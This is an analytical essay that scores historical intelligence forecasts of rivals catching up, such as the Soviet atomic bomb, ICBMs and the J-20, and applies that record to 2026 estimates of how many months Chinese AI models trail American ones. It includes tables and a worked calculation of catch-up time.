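China's progress with older machines gives some idea of how long the next step can take. In July 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer features (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). ASML first sold such machines in the mid-2000s, about 20 years earlier. But Chinese factories could buy ASML's machines for most of that time and had little reason to wait for worse ones, so the lag probably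 exaggerates how long a determined effort takes. James reports planned output of five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

The leading Chinese DUV machine also depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). China evidently got around the restriction, but it still needed the lenses after years of trying to replace foreign suppliers. If it cannot make them itself, it may be able to obtain enough for five machines a year but not for 130.

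| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei may have released its last high-end phone chip (2020) | Wrong by August 2023 |
| China will need many years to build an EUV machine (April 2025) | Wrong about a prototype if Reuters is right, open for a production machine |
| The EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind (December 2024) | Open |
| China will be able to do everything itself by about 2036 (2021) | Open |
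| The prototype will make working chips by 2028, or 2030 | Open |

The 2028 target is the first open forecast to come due. China could meet it with a few working chips from a machine that breaks down every day. A factory needs machines that run almost continuously and print well over a hundred silicon wafers an hour, with few enough faults that customers will buy the chips. No one has published a target date for China to reach that standard.

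## Whether the record shows a consistent bias

Most forecasts about Chinese chipmaking are still open, but many older forecasts can be scored. The table gives one forecast for each event, an official one where possible. A few, such as those for the satellite and the first ICBMs, are not strictly catch-up forecasts.

| Forecast made | Event | Predicted date | Actual date | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
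| July 1948 | First Soviet atomic test | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost 4 years too slow |
| June 1953 | Soviet "full scale" hydrogen device | Not before mid-1954 | August 1953 or November 1955 | Over 10 months too slow, or right |
| December 1955 | First Soviet satellite | By 1958 | October 1957 | About right |
| December 1957 | First ten Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | About mid-1960 | 1 to 2 years too fast |
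| February 1960 | 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | After mid-1963 | Over 2 years too fast |
| April 1962 | Chinese hydrogen bomb | After 1969 | June 1967 | At least 2½ years too slow |
| June 1963 | Indian nuclear test | 4 to 5 years after a decision | May 1974, 2 or 10 years after | Too slow or too fast |
| July 1963 | First Chinese atomic test | Late 1964 or 1965 | October 1964 | About right |
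| October 1964 | More than 700 Soviet ICBM launchers | After mid-1970 | October 1967 | Over 2½ years too slow |
| 1960s | Chinese ICBM | By 1971 | 1980 (full-range test) | About 9 years too fast |
| March 1967 | Soviet crewed Moon landing | 1970–71 | Never | Too fast |
| 1990s | Iranian nuclear weapon | By 2000 | None by 2022 | Over 20 years too fast |
| April 2009 | J-20 fighter in service | 2020 | 2017 | About 3 years too slow |

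Five of the thirteen forecasts were too fast, four were too slow and two were about right. How to classify the other two depends on which test counts as a Soviet hydrogen bomb and on when India's project began. Under any of these classifications, the number of forecasts that were too fast differs from the number that were too slow by at most two.

Choosing different forecasts would change some of the lines. The agencies' 1960 forecast put the Chinese atomic test too early, their July 1963 forecast was about right, and their August 1964 forecast put it too late. Someone could therefore support a claim of either bias by selecting the forecast that fits it.

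Thirteen events are also too few to reveal a moderate bias. Nine of the forecasts have a clear direction, and four of those were too slow. Even if the nine were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of slow forecasts would run from about 14 to 79 percent. The table is therefore evidence only against a very strong bias.

### Two ways to measure an error

The error in years is the actual date minus the predicted date, so a negative error means that the rival matched the leader earlier than predicted. The ratio is the actual lag divided by the predicted lag, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the rival took half as long as predicted.

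The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb about 3.8 years before the CIA's most probable date. The ratio of actual to predicted time depends on the starting date. From August 1945, when the United States first used atomic bombs, the Soviet Union took about 4.0 years and the CIA's date implied 7.9, a ratio of about 0.5. From July 1948, when the CIA made the forecast, the Soviet Union took 1.15 years against a predicted 5.0, a ratio of 0.23.

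The two ratios differ because almost three years had already passed by July 1948. Nobody had to forecast those years, but counting from 1945 adds them to both the actual and the predicted lag, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Wohlstetter had a similar complaint about forecasts of Soviet missile numbers that included launchers already under construction.

The ratio becomes extreme as the event approaches, even if the analysts' views don't change. Five days before the test, the analysts repeated their earlier date, which was then about 1,400 days away. The ratio for that forecast is 0.004.

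A ratio counted from the forecast date tests a forecaster better, because it covers only the time that was still unknown when the forecast was made. A ratio counted from the date the leader got the technology is more useful for comparing full lags between leader and rival. Applying one kind of ratio to a wait measured the other way would be a mistake.

| Forecast that was too slow | Ratio from the leader's date | Ratio from the forecast date |
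|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | 0.85 at most | 0.67 at most |
| J-20 in service | 0.8 | 0.7 |

By either ratio, the forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb was by far the worst of the three. The October 1964 forecast of Soviet launchers falls in between, with a ratio of at most about 0.5 when measured from the forecast date. People usually cite the atomic bomb, but a correction based on it alone would be too large even for the other forecasts that erred in the same direction.

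Averaging the ratios of actual to predicted time can also mislead. If one rival takes half as long as predicted and another takes twice as long, the errors are proportionally equal, but the average ratio is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts tend to be too short. The geometric mean (here the square root of 0.5 times 2) is 1, which correctly shows no bias in either direction.

### Soviet Moon landings and other things that never happened

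Neither measure can be calculated if the rival never matches the leader. For example, US analysts predicted a Soviet crewed Moon landing that never happened, even though they had much better evidence than analysts had in 1948.

In April 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could land on the Moon in about 1969 at the earliest. The Space Review points out that they were guessing, because the Soviet Union had not yet started a landing programme. It did not decide to send a cosmonaut to the Moon until August 1964. In an April 1963 memo in The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing*, the analysts had already concluded that the Soviets would probably try to land before the Americans or at about the same time.

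Satellites then photographed a huge new launch site in Kazakhstan. Astronautix's *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* contains the analysts' reasoning. They expected the site to be ready for a first launch in about mid-1968 and thought the rocket would need at least a year of tests before it could carry people to the Moon, so the earliest date was mid-to-late 1969. They generally added a year or so for setbacks and put the most likely date in 1970 or 1971.

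The Soviet government's own plan at that time was to land no earlier than the third quarter of 1969. The analysts had therefore judged the schedule very well and sensibly expected it to slip, which made the CIA's date more accurate than the one in the Soviet plan.

In June 1969, a month before the first American landing, the agencies moved back their date for a Soviet attempt. They judged in the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) that it would probably not come before 1972, though they could not rule out late 1971. They saw no evidence of major technical trouble, but the Soviet Moon rocket had exploded on its first flight that February, and American intelligence had missed it, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*. A second rocket destroyed its launch pad on 3 July. All four launches of the rocket failed, according to The Space Review's *Peeking behind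 the iron curtain*.

In December 1973 the agencies still thought the Soviets were aiming for a landing, but they judged in the CIA's *Soviet Space Programs* (1973) that it was unlikely before the 1980s. The expected wait had grown from about four years in 1967 to at least six.

There is no good way to include the 1967 forecast in an average, because its measured error keeps growing while the predicted event hasn't happened. The forecast was at least three years too fast as of 1975 and more than 54 years too fast as of late 2026. Leaving it out makes the remaining forecasts look slower than they should. Without the forecasts of the Moon landing and the Iranian bomb, slow forecasts in the first table outnumber fast ones by four to three.

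The median avoids this problem because a rival who never arrives can be placed at the late end of the list. Of the eleven forecasts with a clear result, the median forecast was about right. Another solution is to ask whether the event had happened by a fixed date, since later events can't change the answer. For example, no cosmonaut had landed on the Moon by the end of 1971.

A related problem is that the first recent forecasts to be settled will tend to be those that predicted too late a date. If someone predicted in 2020 that a rival would have a machine in 2035, we can know the result by 2026 only if the rival got it early. This may be why Huawei's gloomy forecast about its own phone chips has already failed while most of the others about Chinese chipmaking remain open. It is too early to count recent forecasts as evidence for a bias.

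### Famous surprises and repeated forecasts

People also remember some errors better than others. Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, argues that legislative inquiries and news investigations publicize failures but not ordinary competence. The Soviet atomic test led to a congressional hearing within weeks. Such hearings are rare when a rival takes longer than forecast, unless a government has gone to war over the forecast, as happened with Iraq in 2003.

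North Korea's missiles show how selectively such forecasts can be remembered. According to a newspaper report that Bollfrass discusses, officials told President Trump that he would have at least four years to slow or stop the development of a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea moved faster, and the forecast looked like another case of underestimation. Hardly anyone mentioned a better forecast from decades earlier, when, Bollfrass notes, intelligence agencies had warned that North Korea would have such a missile about when it did.

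One remedy is to start from a list of predictions instead of a list of surprises, as the CIA's 1989 review did. Of the 17 Soviet weapons it covered, ten arrived later than forecast and one earlier. If the two kinds of error were equally likely and the weapons independent, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen about once in 85 times. This is the best evidence of a consistent bias in the record, and the bias is towards forecasting arrival too early.

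But a list of expected weapons leaves out any weapon that nobody expected. The 17 forecasts also came from the same agencies, which were still reacting to the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s, so they may show little about forecasters in general.

Repeated forecasts of one event distort the count of how many were too early or too late, as they did for Soviet missile numbers. At least six forecasts dated the Soviet atomic bomb too late and at least four dated the Iranian bomb too early, but these are only two cases, and the one with more documented forecasts will seem to be stronger evidence.

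Analysts were also under some pressure to give early dates. In the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Garthoff writes that they sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste money. This would make forecast dates too early, and it may help explain the missile gap. It cannot have been decisive, though, because the same agencies then underestimated the Soviet missile force for most of a decade.

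### Larger studies of forecasting

To get around the small number of cases, researchers have scored hundreds or thousands of forecasts at once. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. Of these forecasts, 94 percent fell on the correct side of even odds. The analysts were also underconfident. When they gave an event a 75 percent chance, about 90 percent would have been more accurate.

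This is an impressive record, but most of those forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead. A typical one was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. Catch-up forecasts often look five or ten years ahead and concern technical work that a rival is hiding, so being good at short-range forecasts does not show that an analyst will be good at them.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time. However, the officials were answering quick survey questions, while the Canadian analysts were writing formal reports, so both results can be right.

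Neither overconfidence nor underconfidence is a bias towards early or late dates. An overconfident analyst gives too narrow a range, and the rival can arrive on either side of it. The officials Friedman studied were especially likely to believe statements that turned out to be false, and this bias might affect dates. If it applies to catch-up forecasts, the direction of the error could depend on how the question is worded. An official might put the chance too high for "The Soviet Union will have a bomb by 1951", which would make the forecast too early, or for "The United States will still have its monopoly in 1951", which would make it too late.

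Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American intelligence judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. Almost 80 percent were correct. Predictions that a country would pursue nuclear weapons were right only 44 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, but 84 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966. Miller credits the improvement to analysts learning from their early mistakes. New satellites are a less likely explanation, because the forecasts improved most for allies such as West Germany and Japan, which the satellites were not watching. If Miller is right, agencies can lose a strong bias within a few years, and correcting their new forecasts for the old bias would then make those forecasts worse.

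Most of these judgements concerned what a country would do within ten years, without naming a date. In the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, Miller finds that judgements giving a more specific period were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right than these, after allowing for other differences. Catch-up forecasts are specific by nature, so the overall success rate of nearly 80 percent probably overstates their accuracy.

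Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used a better format for forecasting dates. In 1988 and 1997 they asked people for the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. For example, someone who sees a 20 percent chance in each five-year period should answer 20, 36 and 67 percent. Unlike the CIA's 1948 forecast, these answers describe a range of possible dates and allow for the chance that the country never becomes a nuclear power.

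The forecasters exaggerated the risk overall, though specialists in nuclear weapons did so less than others. When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, the event failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for everyone else. The researchers warn that their samples were small and that people answered in a hurry. Of the countries studied, only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Many of the others never tried, so the study, like Yusuf's survey, provides little evidence of how long a determined country would take.

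Bollfrass's wider study of American, British and German intelligence scored how well agencies tracked a country's nuclear progress. He found that since the 1960s they had underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they had overestimated them, although American and British assessments were right more than 90 percent of the time. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but an agency can miss a secret plant and still predict a bomb too early, as happened with Argentina.

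### Does the error depend on the case?

Forecasters may make different mistakes about different rivals rather than have a general bias. On this view, they predict too late a date when a capable state gives top priority to a technology that someone else has already shown to work, and too early a date when they wrongly assume that a rival is committed or competent.

The rule fits much of the first table. The Soviet Union was capable, knew that an atomic bomb would work and put it ahead of almost everything else. The same was true of China with the hydrogen bomb, and probably with the J-20. During the missile gap, American analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders were committed to their first ICBM. Forecasters probably also misjudged Iran's commitment, and perhaps its competence.

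The Chinese ICBM does not fit the rule. China had already built a hydrogen bomb quickly, long-range missiles were a proven technology, and China needed an ICBM to reach the United States. The rule implies that American forecasts should have predicted the missile too late, but they predicted it about nine years too early. The Chinese atomic bomb also fits poorly, because the rule implies that forecasts should have predicted it too late, but the July 1963 forecast was about right.

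The Moon landing is the hardest case for the rule. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and after July 1969 it also knew that a landing was possible. In June 1969 the CIA judged that space still had high priority among Soviet national goals. In 1973 it blamed the failures on poor design, poor quality control and bad management, not on "inattention or inadequate effort". A defender of the rule can reply that the Soviet Union was not capable of this particular task, or that it had divided its money among too many space projects. Both replies are plausible, but nobody could have been sure of either before the rockets failed.

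The same objection applies to the cases that fit the rule. People who call the Soviet Union of 1948 capable know that it tested a bomb in 1949. The CIA's analysts thought it was short of uranium and equipment, so they would have classed it as a weak competitor, and applying the rule would have made their forecast even later. In 1958 they believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large missile force as soon as possible, so applying the rule would have made them forecast a faster buildup. The rule would have increased the error in both cases, because it depends on the facts that the analysts had got wrong.

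According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues instead that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had the same control afterwards. This may explain why the calcium evidence had so little effect. It explains later errors less well, because the agencies had a formal system for agreeing on their estimates by the time of the missile gap.

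The rule about capable and committed rivals is still a reasonable summary of the past, but testing whether it can predict anything requires applying it before the result is known. The Chinese EUV machine offers a chance to do that. The technology is proven, the Chinese government has made it a priority, and China has built most of the other things it needs to make advanced chips. If that is enough to make China a capable state, it should be able to do everything itself sooner than about 2036, the date forecast in 2021. The rule will have failed if China still depends on foreign machines in 2036.

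## Whether the record should change estimates of AI catch-up

Most forecasts about Chinese chipmaking will not be resolved for years, but governments and companies already face decisions that depend on how soon Chinese AI models could match American ones. In September 2026, technology leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the AI frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. They feared that AI systems that help build their successors could improve too fast for people to control. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) examines whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead to China. A six-month slowdown seems to risk little if Chinese developers are two years behind, but it could eliminate the lead if they are a few weeks behind.

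### The argument for shorter estimates

One argument for expecting China to catch up soon in AI is based on the Soviet atomic bomb. American experts overestimated how long the Soviet Union, a capable and committed rival, would take to build one. China is also a capable and committed rival, so today's estimates of its lag in AI are probably too long. Few people make the whole argument, but each step has defenders.

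Vice Admiral Dorsett said in 2011 that the United States had consistently underestimated how soon Chinese weapons would be ready. The Chinese hydrogen bomb and the J-20 fighter support his claim. But Chang and Dotson found no general trend even among weapons already known as surprises, and the Chinese ICBM arrived about nine years later than American analysts expected. Experts underestimated some capable and committed rivals, but they could rarely tell in advance which ones they were underestimating.

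Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, provides much of the case that China is such a rival. It calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class and the government highly motivated, with tens of billions of dollars already spent on AI and chips. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, adds that China has often caught up with the West when it made a determined effort.

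Anthropic and Alexander also give reasons for doubt. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have too few chips and too little money to compete at the frontier. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He says they are content to stay a year or two behind while they use AI in factories and weapons. That is a serious national policy, but it gives AI a lower priority than Stalin gave the bomb.

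China's commitment could also change quickly. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern argued in 2024 that if the United States reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, China would declare a national emergency and start racing. The Soviet atomic project had about 50 people in 1943 and became an all-out effort after Hiroshima. A forecaster who extends China's current pace assumes that no similar event will speed it up.

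The last step in the argument, applying the history to today's estimates, is the weakest. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 that the usual estimates were too long and that China had already caught up. But he based this on a new model's test results, which are a different kind of evidence from a forecast. The CIA's analysts in 1948 were guessing at the progress of a project they could not see, whereas anyone can test a published Chinese model. Past mistakes about hidden reactors are no reason to think that the tests are wrong in the same direction.

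History can still be relevant to forecasts of how the lag will change or when China will reach a stated level. But today's forecasters may already have adjusted for past mistakes. Miller found that American analysts lost a strong bias about nuclear programmes within a few years.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the American model that the best Chinese model matches and see how long ago the American model came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

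The US government makes its own measurements at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai on its own servers. It could do this because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai publishes the trained model for anyone to run. CAISI judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

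| Measured by | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best ones from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026, now mainly Chinese | 4 months on average |

A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, scored between two OpenAI models, one released four months earlier and the other one month earlier.

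These measurements agree fairly well on a lag of four to eight months in 2026, but the lag depends on the date of measurement. It is shortest on the day of a big Chinese release, which is also when it gets the most attention. If no better Chinese model had followed GLM-5.2 by September, the lag would have grown from six months to nine without any Chinese laboratory doing worse.

The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and the best American model scored 100. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. A developer's own results will tend to make the lag look shorter. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on standard coding tests,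 but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have been in its training data.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. Converting such a figure into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. A test on which every model scores above 95 percent also can't show a gap of more than five points, however far behind the weaker model is.

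### How forecasts of the lag have turned out

In 2025 Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. Gwern had also assumed that the United States would reach AGI a year before China, or two at most. The lags measured in 2026 are shorter than either expected, although Gwern's forecast is still unresolved because it was about AGI.

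The opposite mistake followed in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) said the model could cut the gap to "weeks". Fedasiuk wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a gap of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

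The test results were more mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted Kimi's wins on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. Kimi beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best general model until June, on 30 of them, but beat its successor, Fable 5, on only 12. An outside index of general ability ranked Kimi third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out the month before, so a lag of weeks was defensible on that index. It was not defensible for hacking, where British and American government testers found Kimi significantly below the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

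By the autumn, estimates of the gap had grown again. In October, Parrack described the American research lead as a few months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop models from being copied.

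| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US lead of 1 to 2 years (Alexander, 2025) | Too slow so far |
| US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if it tightens controls (Anthropic, May 2026) | Open |
| Gap down to weeks (analysts, July 2026) | About right on some tests, too fast for hacking |
| Gap of up to nine months (Ahmed, November 2026) | Open |

The research group State of AI also tracks a prediction that a Chinese model will reach first place on a major leaderboard. At the last update, Chinese models were in the top five on one of the best-known leaderboards but had not taken and held first place.

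These forecasts are too few to reveal a bias, and they have erred in both directions. They have also changed more than the measured lag has. Between July and November, the figure in the headlines went from weeks to nine months, but no measurement shows the lag changing by nearly that much. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China going from up to five years behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". But the largest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, so the five-year figure must be much older or was never a measurement.

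### How AI differs from the atomic bomb

Gordin thinks the atomic forecasters had an easier task than today's AGI forecasters. They were watching one rival, and they already knew how the technology worked. AGI forecasters don't know exactly what they are predicting. A forecast of when a Chinese model will match an existing American one is closer to the atomic case, because the target exists and anyone with access can test it. The two cases still differ in other ways, some of which make the AI forecast easier and some harder.

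AI models improve by degrees, so AI has no single event comparable to a first atomic bomb test that shows a rival has caught up. Kimi K3 matched American models at building web pages in July 2026 but was well behind at hacking that month. The closest Cold War parallel is the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which lagged by nine months or three years depending on which device counted as a match. AI has dozens of possible tests for a match, so someone who wants to show a short or long lag can usually find one that supports it.

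The evidence on AI is also much better. In 1949 American officials had shipping records and an old uranium survey, while CAISI had the whole Chinese model, so gross errors about the present should be less likely. But laboratories do not always publish their best models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September because of safety concerns. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models to themselves. Outsiders comparing AI laboratories therefore have to guess about both sides, whereas American officials in 1948 knew what their own country had. If American laboratories hold back more than Chinese ones, the lag between published models is shorter than the real one.

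Followers in AI can learn from the leader's product in a way that Soviet physicists could not. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models. It also reports that analysts credit Chinese laboratories with using their compute more efficiently. The nearest equivalent in the nuclear record is the study of radioactive debris from a test, which provides much less material than a chatbot that will answer millions of questions.

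Theft could be even quicker, because a trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied them would have the model. Fuchs's drawings saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Parrack warns that stolen weights could erase much or all of the American lead overnight. A country that stole them would still need chips to run the model widely.

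Finally, the target in AI keeps moving. The Soviet Union matched the American bomb of 1945 by exploding one like it in 1949, and this counted as catching up even though the Americans had built better bombs by then. People who ask when China will catch up in AI usually mean with whatever the United States has at that time. Chinese laboratories have repeatedly matched American models since 2023, but each time several months late, so they have not reached the frontier. This would be the same kind of question as the one about the Soviet bomb only if American laboratories stopped advancing.

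### Compute or better methods

Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back a great deal. Its May paper calls compute the most important ingredient in AI and attributes most past gains to using more of it. The paper cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, gaps in those controls and distillation. It thinks the United States might secure its lead of 12 to 24 months if it dealt with the gaps and the distillation.

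Anthropic competes with these laboratories and was asking for policies that would slow them, so it had a reason to argue the case strongly. Osmonbekov instead says Chinese laboratories are narrowing the gap with less compute by being more efficient, which suggests that better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Anthropic argues that such gains have not made up for the shortage, and that laboratories need compute to discover better methods because discovery takes many experiments. But a follower who learns a method from the leader can skip many of those experiments, and may then reproduce the result with far fewer chips than the leader needed to find it.

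According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and scored 147 on the index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, took less than a hundredth as many operations and scored 145. Moonshot may have learned from American models, and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. But even if that figure is ten times too high, Kimi K2 Thinking took less than a tenth of the compute.

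Alexander's rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years also seems to overstate the leader's advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet by mid-2026 Z.ai was only about six months behind the American frontier. Either the rule is wrong or Z.ai made up much of the difference by following others.

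Parrack uses another method to convert compute into research speed. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China in total, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Research speeds up less than proportionally with compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore guesses that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed when both sides have equally good models. On that estimate, a Chinese laboratory working alone would move at slightly over half the American pace.

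Chinese laboratories have stayed roughly the same distance behind, so they must have progressed at about the American pace. If Parrack is right about research speed, something else supplied nearly half of their progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list possible sources. They separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a great deal and American companies could act against it.

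Forecasts now rely on China's shortage of chips much as forecasts in 1947 relied on a supposed shortage of uranium, which led analysts to explain away the calcium deliveries. A forecaster who thinks China has too few chips to keep up has to explain why its models have stayed only four to eight months behind. Distillation and smuggling may explain this, and there is more evidence for them than the 1947 analysts had for their view. But if Chinese models stay as close after American companies have blocked distillation, forecasters should revise their estimates of how much compute China has or how much compute matters.

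### A worked estimate

Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that pace, seven months is equivalent to about 8 points (14 × 7/12).

If the American laboratories stopped completely, Chinese ones would need seven months to gain those 8 points at 14 points a year, or 14 months at half that pace. The half-speed case makes sense if the United States also cut off distillation and smuggled chips, and it is close to Parrack's estimate for a laboratory working alone.

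If the American laboratories keep advancing, a Chinese laboratory can close the gap only by advancing faster than they do. The time it needs is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds.

| US speed (points a year) | Chinese speed (points a year) | Time to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 months |
| 0 | 7 | 14 months |
| 7 | 14 | 14 months |
| 14 | 20 | About 16 months |
| 14 | 16 | About 4 years |
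| 14 | 14 | Never |

When the two speeds are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the wait. Raising the Chinese speed from 16 to 20 points a year cuts it from four years to 16 months. No one can measure the speed of either country's laboratories that precisely, so a forecast of when China will overtake a moving frontier is hardly better than a guess.

The estimate of catch-up time if the frontier stops advancing is much more reliable. The seven-month figure assumes that Chinese laboratories will take as long as American ones did to make the same progress. American analysts made the same assumption about the Soviets in June 1947, when they estimated the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They were right about how long the work would take but wrong by nearly a year about when it started. In AI, the tests give a much better idea of where the follower is starting from.

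The half-speed figure has a worse precedent, because the analysts' largest error about the Soviet bomb was to expect the work to take about twice as long as it had in the United States. Half speed may still be right for China, whose shortage of advanced chips is better documented than the Soviet shortage of uranium was. But anyone who uses the figure should have evidence that Chinese laboratories would slow down that much, and so far the laboratories have not.

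Unreleased models would lengthen both figures. If American laboratories stopped when their internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, the real gap would be ten months, or almost 12 points. Closing it would take ten months at full speed and 20 at half speed. The half-speed figure would also become more likely, because Chinese laboratories could not distil a model that outsiders could not use.

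The index adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier in 2026 by an average of 8 points but only four months, which implies that the frontier is gaining about 24 points a year, not 14. One or two large releases could explain this, and dividing one average by another gives only a rough rate. But if the frontier has sped up that much, a seven-month lag is now 14 points, and a follower gaining 14 points a year would need a year to gain that many. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such index has units of equal size, so gaining 8 points may be much harder at one level than at another. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

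### Applying the historical ratios

The ratios in the earlier section on bias are the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, so a ratio below 1 means the rival arrived earlier than predicted. The estimate of how long a rival would take to catch up with a stopped frontier is a wait that starts now, so the suitable ratios are those that count both waits from the date of the forecast. The February 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers is included because it erred in the opposite direction. Analysts expected at least 140 launchers in about 17 months, but the Soviet Union still had fewer than that after 40 months.

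| Past forecast | Ratio | Applied to 7 months | Applied to 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, July 1948 | 0.23 | About 7 weeks | About 3 months |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb, April 1962 | 0.67 at most | Under 5 months | Under 10 months |
| J-20 in service, April 2009 | 0.7 | About 5 months | About 10 months |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, February 1960 | Over 2.4 | Over 16 months | Over 33 months |
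| Soviet Moon landing, March 1967 | None | Never | Never |

A forecaster could get almost any adjustment to AI estimates by choosing which row of the record to apply. Multiplying every estimate by 0.23, for example, would treat the forecast that most overestimated a rival's catch-up time as typical. The median forecast was about right, so if a forecaster had to use a single multiplier, the best supported one would be 1.

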